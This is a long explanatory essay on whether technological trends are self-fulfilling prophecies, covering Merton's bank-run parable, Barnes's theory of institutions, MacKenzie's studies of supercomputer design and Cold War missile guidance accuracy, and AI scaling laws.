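# Technological Trajectories as Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, from Missile Accuracy and Moore's Law to AI Scaling

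## What it means to call a technological trend self-fulfilling

A technological trajectory is a lasting pattern in how a technology changes. For decades chip makers have fitted more components onto each chip, and during the Cold War missile designers made warheads land closer and closer to their targets. Scholars have long disagreed about why such patterns last. Some attribute them to the technology itself, because each advance leads to the next. Others argue that a trend continues partly because firms, laboratories and governments expect it to continue and plan accordingly. If so, the trend is self-fulfilling in the sense that the forecast is one of the causes of the outcome.

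A technological trend continues only if people design each new component, pay for the factory and get the process to work. After the trend has held for long enough, it starts to look like a fact about the technology, and analysts extend it as a straight line. The effort needed to sustain it can grow a great deal while the line stays straight. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a paper on progress in AI software, repeats an estimate that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it took in the early 1970s. That means research staff grew by 6 or 7 per cent a year for more than forty years. An explanation of the steady trend therefore has to cover both why research kept yielding denser chips and why companies kept hiring the researchers.

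### Determinism and social shaping

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, divide it into a theory of society and a theory of technology. As a theory of society, it holds that inventions cause social change. The historian Lynn White, for instance, traced feudalism to the stirrup, which let a mounted warrior strike hard without falling off and so made an expensive class of horsemen worth supporting. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this theory is partly true, although the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England. They object more firmly to the theory of technology, which assumes that technology changes independently of society, and they give Moore's law as the most famous example of a trend that people treat almost as a law of nature. A serious argument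 for this assumption is that several people often make the same invention independently, as William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas pointed out in 1922. They suggested that the steamboat was inevitable once the boat and the steam engine existed. Critics reply that inventions which look identical often differ in important ways when examined closely. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because people may still have independently invented the same kind of thing.

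Social shaping is the view that social, economic and political choices affect what a technology becomes, including its technical details. Thomas Edison's light bulb shows how economics can shape such a detail. Edison had to match the price of gas lighting, and the copper in his wires was a large cost. Wires carrying less current would need less copper, so he knew he needed a filament with high electrical resistance before he had found a material for it. Another of MacKenzie and Wajcman's cases, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes, is the German chemical firm I. G. Farben. The firm and its predecessors learned to combine substances with hydrogen at high pressure, and used the method to make first ammonia, then wood alcohol, then gasoline from coal. The American firm Du Pont took the first two steps but did not go on to gasoline, even though each step seems to lead to the next. The German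 state wanted independence from foreign raw materials in wartime, while Du Pont worked in a very different environment. Sponsors do not always get what they ask for, however. The American military wanted smaller electronics, but the approach it originally preferred lost to the integrated circuit.

### The bank run and the coin

The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy comes from sociology. Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) explains it with a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, which alarms others, who join them. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the Last National fails and the rumour comes true. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the belief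 true. Afterwards, the person who spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that he was right all along.

Merton contrasted self-fulfilling prophecies with predictions in astronomy. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Forecasts about chips differ at least in that the next generation of chips would not arrive if every engineer forgot about it.

All of Merton's examples were misfortunes, among them racial discrimination and the student who worries so much about failing that he fails. The Edinburgh sociologist Barry Barnes saw in the early 1980s that the same mechanism also sustains ordinary life. Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, explains Barnes's reasoning with the example of a coin. A metal disc is money only because people share the practice of treating it as money. Each person accepts it because others will accept it, and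 they accept it for the same reason.

The people who treat the coin as money are not mistaken, because their belief is true for as long as enough people hold it. The belief also has material effects. Bloor notes that somebody with nothing that others will accept as money may not eat. Belief had also kept the Last National open before it ruined the bank, because a sound bank stays sound only while its depositors think it is. In Bloor's view, Merton missed this because he looked for the mechanism only where he disliked the results. Barnes's version gives a useful definition of an institution as a pattern of behaviour that lasts because people expect it to last and have interests in it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie later argued that technological trajectories are institutions of this kind.

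Some sociologists think Barnes stretched the idea too far. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, keeps the term for cases in which at least some of those involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected a reality that it had helped to create. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs calls it a convention instead. Technological trends are hard to classify this way. An engineer who has spent ten years on the next generation of chips presumably knows that the trend depends on such work, but an investor looking at the chart may not. For explaining a trend, though, the label matters less than Biggs's test of whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. A patient who expects relief from morphine and gets it might have felt the same relief without expecting it, whereas the Last National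 failed only because its depositors believed it would.

The test is hard to apply because people can act in line with a belief without acting because of it. Biggs raises this doubt about one of Merton's own cases. White Americans who denied Black Americans a decent education said they believed Black people were less intelligent, but Biggs suspects that this belief mostly rationalised hatred and fear. Similarly, a chip maker may cite Moore's law to its shareholders to justify a factory it would have built anyway for ordinary commercial reasons.

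### Three trends

Missile accuracy is the oldest of the three main cases. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built increasingly accurate long-range nuclear missiles. Engineers measure this accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads should land. Much of the improvement came from better inertial guidance, which steers a missile by measuring its accelerations, with no outside signal. High accuracy matters most for counterforce, the targeting of an opponent's weapons and command posts, so the trend had military sponsors as well as critics who feared it would make a first strike tempting.

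Moore's law, named after the chip engineer Gordon Moore, is the expectation that the number of components on a chip will double regularly, at first every year and later about every two years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes it as a lasting engineering expectation that organised investment, rather than a theorem of nature.

AI scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The error falls smoothly as these inputs grow, with diminishing returns. In *AI's Scale*, MacKenzie (2026) calls the formulas empirical generalisations, not laws of physics. He also cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s.

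A scaling law does not specify that growth rate. It gives the error to expect from a certain amount of compute. How much compute developers supply from year to year (the input path) depends on budgets, the supply of chips and electricity, and funders' confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres a bet that computing power will remain important. Published scaling laws are not enough to predict whether AI progress up to 2030 will slow, hold its pace or speed up sharply, all of which the report considers plausible.

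### Contributing to a trend and producing it

The claim that belief contributes to a trend means that if people had expected less, they would have done less, and the trend would have slowed or changed direction. This claim is plausible and testable. The claim that belief alone produces a trend is extravagant, because it implies that any improvement would come about if enough people counted on it. Critics who refute this stronger claim sometimes think they have refuted the modest one too.

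Research on pain relief shows how belief can contribute to an outcome alongside a real cause. In one design that Biggs describes, doctors give a painkiller openly to one group of patients and secretly, through a drip already in place, to another. The relief in the second group comes from the drug, and any extra relief in the first comes from belief. The two contributions add up, and even a large one from belief would not mean that the drug was ineffective.

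Biggs uses Charles Ponzi as an example of a self-fulfilling belief with no real basis. Ponzi took money from investors in Boston after the First World War and eventually promised them 50 per cent in 45 days. He said the profit would come from trading postal coupons between countries, but he never attempted the trade. He paid early investors with later investors' money, and the payments drew in more investors, so for a while the belief in high returns produced those returns. The scheme inevitably collapsed. Faith in Moore's law, by contrast, may help a company raise money for a factory that makes real chips, but it cannot make a transistor work at a size that physics rules out.

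A socially sustained trend can still be hard to stop. Merton argued that a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people give up the belief that started it, and he wrote that questioning such deep-rooted beliefs is "no simple act of the will". His example of a bank run shows why. Even a depositor who knows the rumour is false and understands how a run works has good reason to join the queue if she expects others to join it.

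Technology adds the pressure of competition. MacKenzie and Wajcman observe that firms in a competitive market must keep changing to survive, and that the threat of war puts similar pressure on states, which risk defeat if they fall behind. They conclude that technical change feels so compelling because technology is bound up with society, not because it stands outside it. Coins are a simpler example, since no single person can take them out of circulation even though no law of physics keeps them there.

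### What different kinds of evidence can show

Asking participants can't settle whether belief contributed to a trend because, as Biggs points out, a self-fulfilling prophecy looks the same to them as a forecast that was simply accurate. The clearest test is to change beliefs at random. In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had unusual potential, and later compared those pupils' results with their classmates'. Researchers can't run such an experiment on chip makers' belief in Moore's law, so they have to rely on several weaker kinds of evidence, each with a different gap.

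Theory can show that the mechanism is coherent and what it requires, but not that it operated in a particular case. Historians use interviews and archives to find out what engineers and officials expected and what reasons they gave. A memorandum from the time is better evidence than a recollection thirty years later, because people tend to remember events as more orderly once they know the project succeeded. But even the memorandum's writer may have given the argument that would win the budget and left out the motive. Historians can also use company records of spending, staffing and product targets to check whether a firm's conduct changed when its expectations did.

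Statistics on many technologies can show how regular the trends are, and whether costs fall more reliably with time or with the quantity produced. They are much less useful for isolating the effect of belief. Economic historians face a similar problem with bank failures. They try to predict failures from each bank's earlier finances and from outside shocks, and panic becomes a plausible explanation for the ones they cannot predict. But other factors they did not measure could also explain those failures.

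Experiments on AI training allow far more control than historical studies of missiles. Researchers can vary the size of a model, the data and the compute, and measure the error each time. This shows how much increasing an input reduces the error under the test conditions, but not whether anyone will pay for the next, much larger input.

Attempts to stop or slow a trend come closest to testing what would have happened otherwise, because a firm or government actually changes course. But such attempts are few, and those who stop often have reasons, such as rising costs or technical trouble, that might have slowed the trend anyway. An announced halt may also leave expectations largely unchanged. Similarly, in an experiment Biggs mentions, a third of the people given a placebo believed they had taken caffeine even though researchers had told them it was a placebo.

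## The theoretical argument that trajectories are institutions

### What market models left out

The idea of a technological trajectory came from economists who found the standard (neoclassical) account of technical change inadequate. In that account, a firm surveys the available ways of making a product and picks the most profitable one at current prices. If wages rise, it switches to a method that needs less labour. The American economist Sidney Winter objected that information costs money, so a firm that wanted to maximise profit would gather only the information worth its price. But it couldn't know which information that was without gathering more.

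Winter and his collaborator Richard Nelson turned to the work of Herbert Simon, who had argued that firms follow rules of thumb and look for better ones only when results are no longer good enough. For example, American makers of high-performance computers appear to have priced their machines for years at three times the manufacturing cost, and the supercomputer firm Cray Research set its research and development budget at 15 per cent of revenue. A rule like Cray's determines how much a firm spends on research, but not what its engineers work on.

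Nelson and Winter's *In search of useful theory of innovation* (1977) proposed that engineers often follow a natural trajectory, a direction of improvement they pursue as a matter of course. The paper was part of their effort to explain the content of research as well as its cost. After one successful drug, chemists look for a similar drug that works better. Aircraft designers vary a few elements of an earlier successful aircraft and try to solve the problems its designers had avoided. Each success is the obvious starting point for the next search, so the same kind of improvement can go on for decades. One of their examples was the steady mechanisation of manual work.

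The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi developed the idea further. Economists at the time explained innovation either by demand-pull, in which customers' wants lead to new products, or by technology-push, in which new products come from science. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, objected that demand-pull treats technology as a set of options from which firms choose, while technology-push ignores economic activity. He proposed instead the technological paradigm, a term he adapted from Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists share a way of working. Engineers within a paradigm share a body of knowledge, a sense of which problems are worth solving and how to approach them, and often a basic design. A trajectory is the path of improvement that the paradigm makes possible.

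*Technology and the Economy* (Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini, 2002) explains that engineers can plot the technological trajectory of aircraft in speed, range, take-off weight and the load on each unit of wing area. For semiconductors, they can plot the number of transistors on a chip. Much of the knowledge behind such improvements is tacit, meaning that even the people who have it would struggle to write it down. A manual on making microprocessors is of little use to somebody who lacks the skill to follow it.

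This helps explain several things the market model explains poorly. Firms in the same industry, paying roughly the same prices, differ persistently in how productive and inventive they are. If every firm could choose from the same technologies, those differences should disappear, but they make sense if each firm learns mainly by extending what it already does. Countries' strengths also follow old skills more closely than local demand. Switzerland is landlocked, yet Swiss firms became strong in marine engines, probably because they already knew how to build machinery well. The economist Christopher Freeman reviewed innovations that others had called demand-led and found that most were fairly minor improvements along established trajectories. Demand can therefore influence which improvements come next without explaining where the trajectory came from.

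Dosi and colleagues also predict that if a paradigm guides progress, the same pattern should appear under different market conditions, such as cheap or expensive labour, and should break mainly when the underlying knowledge changes radically. In their account, society can strongly influence the choice of paradigm, as military requirements did in the early years of silicon microelectronics. Once a paradigm is chosen, prices influence which problems engineers work on, but only within limits that the paradigm sets.

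### Two meanings of "natural"

MacKenzie agreed that these patterns were real but objected to the word "natural". In *Knowing Machines* (1996), a collection of his essays, he pointed out that the word has two meanings. It can describe what people do as a matter of course, as when a chemist with a successful drug looks for a better one like it. It can also describe what nature produces. Engineers' training, habits and employers can make a direction of research natural in the first sense without any law of nature behind it.

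The word "trajectory" makes the two meanings easy to confuse. Someone who throws a stone chooses its initial direction, and after that physical forces alone determine its path. Applied to technology, the image suggests that society may choose the initial paradigm but technical forces govern everything afterwards. MacKenzie thought Nelson and Winter mostly used the harmless first meaning. Dosi sometimes seemed to him to slip into the second, as when Dosi wrote that normal technical progress "maintains a momentum of its own".

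MacKenzie accepted the momentum but denied that it ever belongs to the technology alone, because people have to renew it with each generation of machines. Du Pont's history supports him. The company followed I. G. Farben only part of the way and stopped short of gasoline, a choice that an object with physical momentum does not have.

He also thought the word discouraged research. Economists and sociologists had written at length about the economic effects of cheap microchips, but he found hardly any published work on why chips improved at such a regular rate. Dosi himself had described Moore's law as almost a natural law of the industry. Scholars who see a trend this way can study its effects but have little reason to look for its causes.

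### A forecast that set the specification

MacKenzie explained technological trajectories as self-fulfilling prophecies. His main example was the supercomputer, the fastest type of computer of its time. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how quickly supercomputers would improve. One estimate was a factor of ten every five years, or a doubling about every eighteen months. A new machine took years to build, so designers needed such an estimate to judge roughly how fast its future rivals would be.

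The designer of a machine called the ETA10 described to MacKenzie how he had used this reasoning. He began by deciding that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. He then asked an expert on microchips how much faster the basic chips were likely to become, and the answer was about four times. The rest had to come from parallelism, in which several processors work on a problem at once. Since the gains multiply, the calculation was simple:

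required gain from parallelism = 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5

The designer started with the goal of a tenfold gain, rather than working it out from what the available technology could deliver, and the machine's architecture had to make up whatever the chips could not provide. Had the expert promised a fivefold gain from chips, parallelism would have had to supply only a factor of two. MacKenzie thought that most mainstream designers worked similarly. They kept the old architecture where faster components alone could deliver the expected speed, which reduced the risk and made it easier to run existing programs, and changed it when the components fell short.

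The forecast therefore raised the designers' ambitions. With new chips and no other change, the ETA10 would have been only about four times as fast as its predecessor, so its designer accepted the extra trouble of parallelism to reach the expected speed. Less obviously, the forecast also limited ambition. A fivefold gain from parallelism would have made the machine twenty times as fast, and supercomputer designers had a reputation for wanting the fastest machine possible. But a higher target meant a greater risk of failure and a higher price, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. Managers and financiers would have restrained a designer who ignored these constraints. The expected rate gave everyone a way to judge how much ambition was realistic.

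This is good evidence that a forecast can enter a design directly, although it comes from one designer's account of his own work. MacKenzie had not yet been able to interview Seymour Cray, the best-known designer in the field, or the designers of the Japanese machines. Another possible explanation is that the industry expected a tenfold gain because experience had shown that good engineers could achieve about that much at a price customers would pay. In that case the forecast mostly summarised technical and commercial limits, and designers would have ended up in much the same place without it. MacKenzie would presumably reply that designers needed a yardstick because nobody knew those limits in advance. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which the forecast and the limits implied different targets.

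### Why he called it an institution

MacKenzie argued that a trend of this kind doesn't depend on enthusiasm, even though everyone in supercomputing wanted faster machines. Workers have often opposed mechanisation because they feared for their jobs, and some managers have disliked the expense and uncertainty. One powerful argument for mechanisation has been that other firms and countries will mechanise anyway, and that a firm that refuses will go out of business. A manager who accepts this argument buys the machines and gives competitors one more reason to do the same. Similarly, opponents of more accurate missiles often felt unable to resist a trend they assumed was inevitable.

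Economists already had a way to describe part of this. Paul David studied how the QWERTY keyboard became standard even though he considered it inferior. He suggested that one system can beat its rivals merely because buyers expect it to. Typists want to learn the layout they expect offices to use, which gives offices a reason to choose that layout. Brian Arthur's mathematical models show how a technology with no clear initial advantage can become better in practice because people adopt it.

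MacKenzie noted that this work mostly concerned a single choice between alternatives, whereas a trajectory involves a long series of decisions. Once almost everyone has learned one keyboard, the standard can persist with little further effort, but each new machine tests the belief that computers will keep getting faster. If the machine meets expectations, people have a reason to plan for the next one, while a run of disappointing machines would presumably weaken the belief.

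In the sociological version of the argument, a trajectory is an institution in Barnes's sense, sustained by people's interests as well as their expectations. A supplier that has invested in tools for the next generation of chips wants that generation to arrive on time, whatever its managers thought when the trend began. Over time, people also build the expected improvement into budgets, product plans and routine calculations, and can then act on the belief without thinking about it. The ETA10's designer, for example, could write a factor of ten into his requirements without a theory of progress in computing.

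On this view, a trend lasts for reasons other than being the best one available. MacKenzie went further and argued that people often judge a technology to be the best because it won. His claim is plausible for technologies that improve as more people use them, because the winner receives the money and attention that might have improved its rivals. It is harder to defend where engineers can measure performance directly. A faster computer finishes the same calculation sooner whether or not anyone believes in it, although belief may have influenced how much money went into making computers faster.

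### How far the material world limits the prophecy

MacKenzie did not claim that believing in a technology is enough to make it work. He wrote that many widely held predictions about technology turn out to be false and that not every pattern of change can become an institution. The properties of materials and devices help determine which patterns can. In the supercomputer example, the designer chose the tenfold target, but the fourfold gain from chips came from an expert's judgement of what chip makers could achieve. If chips had stopped improving, parallelism would have had to provide the whole tenfold gain, and eventually the target would have become too expensive or impossible.

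MacKenzie also sympathised with the economists' reasons for describing trajectories as natural. They were arguing against colleagues who treated technology as infinitely flexible, so that the right prices would produce any invention. His usual opponents were technological determinists, who made the opposite mistake. He and the economists agreed that neither markets nor societies can shape technology at will.

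Some disagreement remains, however. Dosi and colleagues, writing about research on social shaping in general, accept that social and political forces affect both the choice of a paradigm and the trajectories within it. But they think much of this research goes too far, because the growth of technical knowledge has "an inner logic and inner constraints" that economic and social forces can hardly overcome in the short term.

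Much of this dispute disappears when the question is specific enough. An inner logic could explain why engineers trying to improve a chip keep finding that smaller components help, but not why a company pays those engineers or wants the result in two years rather than five. MacKenzie's argument is strongest on these questions of funding and timing. The two accounts do conflict about what ends a trend. If Dosi and colleagues are right, a lasting break should usually follow a radical change in knowledge. MacKenzie's account also allows a trend to slow or change direction because people stop expecting it to continue, even if the knowledge stays the same.

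### From promise to requirement

A forecast about supercomputers was useful to designers because the whole industry already took it seriously. Supporters of a new technology have no forecast with that credibility, so they have to begin with promises. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip studied how such promises come to bind people. *Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) argues that promises turn into requirements at several connected levels.

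The process usually begins with a vague promise about what a technology could do. The promise attracts more support if it addresses a problem that many people consider urgent and if the person making it has a good record. Funders and researchers then try to specify what the technology would have to do to fulfil the promise, and they set up a project with its own money and some protection from demands for immediate results. The promise is now a list of things the researchers must deliver, and they may have trouble getting more money if they fail. Partial results lead to a more precise promise and another round of requirements. Over several rounds, the gap between the promise and the actual technology may narrow.

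One of van Lente's levels is western culture's general faith in technology, which he illustrates with the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. A race puts pressure even on people who doubt the promise. A firm's managers may question whether viewers want sharper pictures but still decide they cannot let a foreign competitor get there first. MacKenzie's argument about mechanisation relies on the same pressure.

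Other researchers took up the subject, and in 2006 Mads Borup and colleagues surveyed what had become known as the sociology of expectations. Researchers in this field study how others use predictions to raise money, coordinate their work and cope with uncertainty, rather than trying to predict technology themselves. Joly and Le Renard (2021), who examined past promises about genetics and nuclear energy, find that promises attract attention, make a new technology look necessary or highly desirable, and align the expectations of many different people. Once laboratories, suppliers and regulators are preparing for the same future, it becomes easier to reach than alternatives nobody has prepared for.

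Later research also found that promises can defeat themselves. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies* examines flexible organic electronics and drug delivery by nanoparticles. Broad promises about these technologies impressed policymakers but were too vague for firms to know which products customers would buy. Firms therefore waited for others to invest first, which held back the technologies everyone expected. A forecast of a tenfold gain in five years avoids much of this problem because it gives designers, suppliers and customers a number and a date. An expectation probably has to be about that specific to sustain a regular trend.

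A more general difficulty is that expectations are everywhere. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes technical developments as saturated with predictions, many of them informal. If so, failed technologies had believers too, and finding believers behind a successful one explains very little. According to a review by the social scientist Brian Martin, one of the main arguments of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* is that scholars should analyse successes and failures in the same way. Martin also thinks the essays reveal some limits of the social-shaping approach "even in the most capable hands". To explain why one prophecy came true and another did not, a sociologist needs to know more than how strongly people believed each one, often something about money or materials.

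### Four tests

The simplest test of MacKenzie's theory is whether people set their targets from the forecast, as the ETA10's designer did. Company plans and technical specifications can show whether others did too, and they are most informative where the forecast differed from the target a firm would have chosen on ordinary commercial grounds. If engineers first worked out what they could build and only later pointed out that it matched the trend, the forecast was only a description. A firm can also take its target from a forecast and then miss it, so a match between forecast and target does not show that the prophecy fulfilled itself.

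Another useful question is whether the same knowledge leads to different technologies when people have different goals. The historian David Noble studied two methods of automating machine tools, which cut and shape metal. Record-playback left control of the machine with the skilled machinist, while numerical control moved it to management, and Noble argued that American managers preferred numerical control largely for that reason. MacKenzie added that a firm which pursued control at the expense of profit would normally lose out to its competitors, and that military funding had probably protected the American toolmakers from this. If engineers with much the same knowledge develop different technologies for different sponsors, knowledge alone cannot have determined the direction. Cases where they develop the same technology are harder to interpret, because designers like to describe their choices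 as technically necessary, and a method can become so habitual that nobody notices the alternatives.

A third question is whether a trend changes when institutions change but the physics does not, as when a government cancels a programme or an industry abandons a shared schedule. If progress slows after a large budget cut, this shows only that research costs money, which a determinist can accept. Evidence about the role of belief is more direct when expectations change before budgets do, or when firms with similar resources begin to plan for different rates of improvement, provided that technical problems were not already slowing the trend.

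Finally, the costs of many unrelated products may fall steadily without a shared plan or a famous forecast. If so, a regular curve alone is poor evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Such cases would be strong evidence against the idea that industries need an explicit plan to produce smooth progress, but weaker evidence against MacKenzie's broader claim, because an institution doesn't need a coordinator. Managers can mechanise because they expect their rivals to do so, without ever meeting or agreeing on a schedule.

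## What interviews and archives show about missile accuracy

MacKenzie's most detailed study of a technological trajectory concerns the guidance of long-range nuclear missiles. He set out the argument in a 1987 chapter, "Missile Accuracy", and gave the full history in a 1990 book, *Inventing Accuracy*. There he argued that accurate missiles were not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. In his account, engineers had to build the instruments and also persuade the armed services to want accuracy.

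He interviewed guidance engineers, officers and officials, and read technical papers and government documents. Secrecy limited what he could learn from either. Bollay (1966) wrote *A Critical Meeting on the Development of Inertial Navigation*, a teaching case for engineering students about a 1949 briefing, and remarked in it that the precise state of the art was still classified. Interviews can reveal things documents leave out, such as who taught whom, but people who have spent a career on accuracy may overrate how much their own efforts mattered. A White House file from 1972, then top secret and since declassified, is a useful check on such recollections.

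### How a missile measures its own motion

Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), the official history of the laboratory that designed much of the American equipment, compares an inertial guidance system to a blindfolded passenger who feels a car accelerate, brake and turn.

Accelerometers measure the missile's acceleration. A simple one is a small weight between two springs. When the missile speeds up, the weight lags behind and squeezes one spring, and the acceleration can be worked out from how far the spring is squeezed. Three accelerometers at right angles cover every direction.

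To use the accelerometers' readings, the computer has to track which way each accelerometer points. Engineers therefore mount them on a stable platform, which keeps its orientation while the missile turns around it. The platform also carries gyroscopes, whose spinning wheels react predictably when turned. Even a slight rotation of the platform produces a signal, and motors turn it back.

The computer adds up the accelerations over time to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get position. It needs to know the position and velocity at launch, and it has to correct for gravity. Gravity pulls equally on the small weight and on the missile around it, so an accelerometer in free fall reads zero even as it plunges towards the ground. The computer calculates what gravity should be at its estimated position and adds that to the reading:

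acceleration = accelerometer reading + calculated gravity

velocity = launch velocity + accumulated acceleration

position = launch position + accumulated velocity

A ballistic missile steers for only about three minutes, while its engines burn. Its computer calculates how much more velocity the missile needs to coast to the target, and shuts the engines down when that amount reaches zero. In the simplest designs, nothing corrects the warhead's path after that. If a velocity error of one foot per second stayed the same through half an hour of coasting, the warhead would miss its target by 1,800 feet.

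Designers keep an error budget, a list of everything that can push the warhead off course and how far each can push it. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares, and the largest item dominates. *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* (1960) gives the CEP of two guidance systems for an early American intercontinental missile at a range of 5,500 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1,852 metres). It was 0.44 nautical miles for radio-inertial guidance, which used tracking from the ground, and 1.25 nautical miles for the all-inertial system.

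Neither figure included errors from winds during re-entry, uncertainty about the Earth's shape and gravity, or imprecise engine shutdown, which together came to about 0.5 nautical miles. Combining these errors with each figure by the square-root rule gives totals of about 0.67 and 1.35 nautical miles. Even perfect guidance would have left the 0.5-nautical-mile error, so better gyroscopes alone could not make the missile accurate.

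### The argument that a closed box could not navigate

In the 1940s it was not obvious that inertial guidance would work. No instrument inside a sealed box can distinguish acceleration from gravity. If the platform tilts slightly, its instruments register part of the Earth's gravity as sideways acceleration, and the computer records movement that didn't happen. A plumb line can't show which way is down, because acceleration moves it too.

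The physicist George Gamow, who sat on an Air Force advisory panel, concluded that the military was wasting its money. Charles Stark Draper, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) engineer who founded the laboratory, also advised the Air Force. *Inventing Accuracy*, a student essay on MacKenzie's book (Koch and Chanoch, 2011), retells how Draper then arranged a classified conference and invited Gamow, along with every group the Air Force was paying to work on the problem. Gamow didn't come, and people took his absence as an admission that he was wrong.

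This was a shrewd way to win an argument about funding, but there was also a technical answer. If the box can calculate gravity, it does not have to distinguish it from acceleration. A vehicle that starts from a known place and tracks how far it has travelled round the Earth can calculate which way is down. Draper's student Walter Wrigley had laid the theoretical foundations in his 1941 dissertation.

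A more practical objection was that small errors would grow out of control. Bollay, who had been a technical director at the aircraft company North American Aviation, described how his team met this objection in 1949 from a distinguished scientist he called Dr X. If an accelerometer always reads slightly too high, by an amount Δa, the error in position after time *t* is:

position error = ½ × Δa × *t*²

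The error grows with the square of the flight time, so a flight ten times as long has a hundred times the error. A drifting gyroscope is worse because the platform tilts further every minute, which makes the error grow with the cube of the time. Dr X reasoned that a guidance system good enough for 200 miles would be hopeless over thousands.

The company's chief of guidance replied that the formula holds only for a flat Earth. On a long flight, the system has to keep tilting its platform to stay level with the curved surface below. Suppose the accelerometer reads too high. The computer thinks the vehicle has moved further than it has, and tilts the platform too far. The tilted accelerometer now feels a little of the Earth's gravity, in the direction opposite to the original error. The mistake therefore corrects itself, and the estimated position swings back and forth like a pendulum with a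 period of 84.4 minutes. The German physicist Max Schuler had described the effect in 1923. The error becomes:

position error = *R* × (Δa ÷ *g*) × (1 − cos(2π*t* ÷ 84.4 minutes))

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, about 4,000 miles, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An accelerometer error of one ten-thousandth of *g* never puts the vehicle more than 0.8 miles off, whereas the flat-Earth formula would give an error of about 31 miles after a flight of 169 minutes. The error from gyroscope drift still grows, but in the long run only in proportion to time. At the drift of 0.01 degrees an hour that the company had measured in its laboratory, this error came to about a mile in 84 minutes.

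Dr X said he would not have thought such precision possible. Bollay was recalling a meeting that his own side had won, but Stuart Symington, who had called the meeting as Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in 1966 that the briefing had changed people's thinking. The pendulum effect mattered most for aircraft and for cruise missiles, which steer all the way to the target. Ballistic missiles relied on a short burn and much better instruments for their accuracy.

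Draper gave the most persuasive demonstration in February 1953. His laboratory had equipped a bomber with SPIRE, an inertial system that had no star tracker to correct it. He flew from Massachusetts to Los Angeles, where engineers were about to discuss whether wholly inertial flight was possible, and told them he had just done it. Over the Rockies, SPIRE had detected a change in the wind, and the autopilot had turned the aircraft almost 35 degrees to correct for it. The turn alarmed the pilot until he found that they were still on course. Draper told the meeting that they had finished a few miles off.

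The Air Force had been paying for experimental systems since 1947, so it believed in them before there was proof that they worked. But that belief could not have made the systems accurate without good gyroscopes. The calculation that gave an error of one mile gives an error of more than a thousand miles if the gyroscopes drift by 12 degrees an hour, which was typical of flight gyroscopes in the Second World War.

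### What accuracy was worth

A nuclear warhead that lands a mile from the centre of a city still destroys much of the city. A missile silo is a small target reinforced with concrete and steel, and a warhead has to explode close by. The distance within which it destroys the silo is its lethal radius. If warheads scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one of them destroys the silo is:

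kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

A warhead with a lethal radius of 200 metres has about a 16 per cent chance of destroying its target if its CEP is 400 metres, 50 per cent if it is 200 metres and 94 per cent if it is 100 metres. An attacker would need four warheads with a CEP of 200 metres to match one with a CEP of 100 metres, assuming each succeeds or fails independently.

More explosive power is a poor substitute for accuracy. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the radius takes a warhead about eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP increases the kill probability by the same amount.

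American officials made a similar comparison in *Brooke Letter* (1972), a declassified White House file. The Minuteman III missile had a CEP of 0.16 nautical miles, and the Defense Department hoped to reduce it to 0.075. It also wanted to replace the 170-kiloton warheads with warheads of up to 500 kilotons. In the formula, the better accuracy multiplies the exponent by about 4.6, while a 500-kiloton warhead multiplies it by only about 2. The staff estimated that 1,000 of the more accurate missiles, with three warheads each, would leave 115 of 1,600 Soviet silos intact with the existing warheads and 35 with the larger ones. The file expresses doubt that the larger warheads would add much value.

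### How Draper found customers

Accuracy requirements for the Atlas missile became looser in the early 1950s, which is hard to explain if military need alone drove accuracy upwards. The original specification called for an accuracy of 1,500 feet. An expert committee that the Air Force set up in 1953 recommended accepting 2 to 3 nautical miles instead, because nuclear weapons were becoming lighter and more powerful. Because of the looser figure, the committee called for a study of all-inertial guidance. Draper insisted that he could beat even the old requirement.

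The services therefore adopted inertial guidance when, on the Atlas figures, radio was more accurate at intercontinental range. Inertial guidance appealed mainly because it needed no ground station and an enemy could not jam it. According to Koch and Chanoch, MacKenzie found that Draper's allies, whom he called the "guidance mafia", played down accuracy while radio had the advantage. Once inertial guidance had prevailed, the obvious way to improve it was to make it more accurate.

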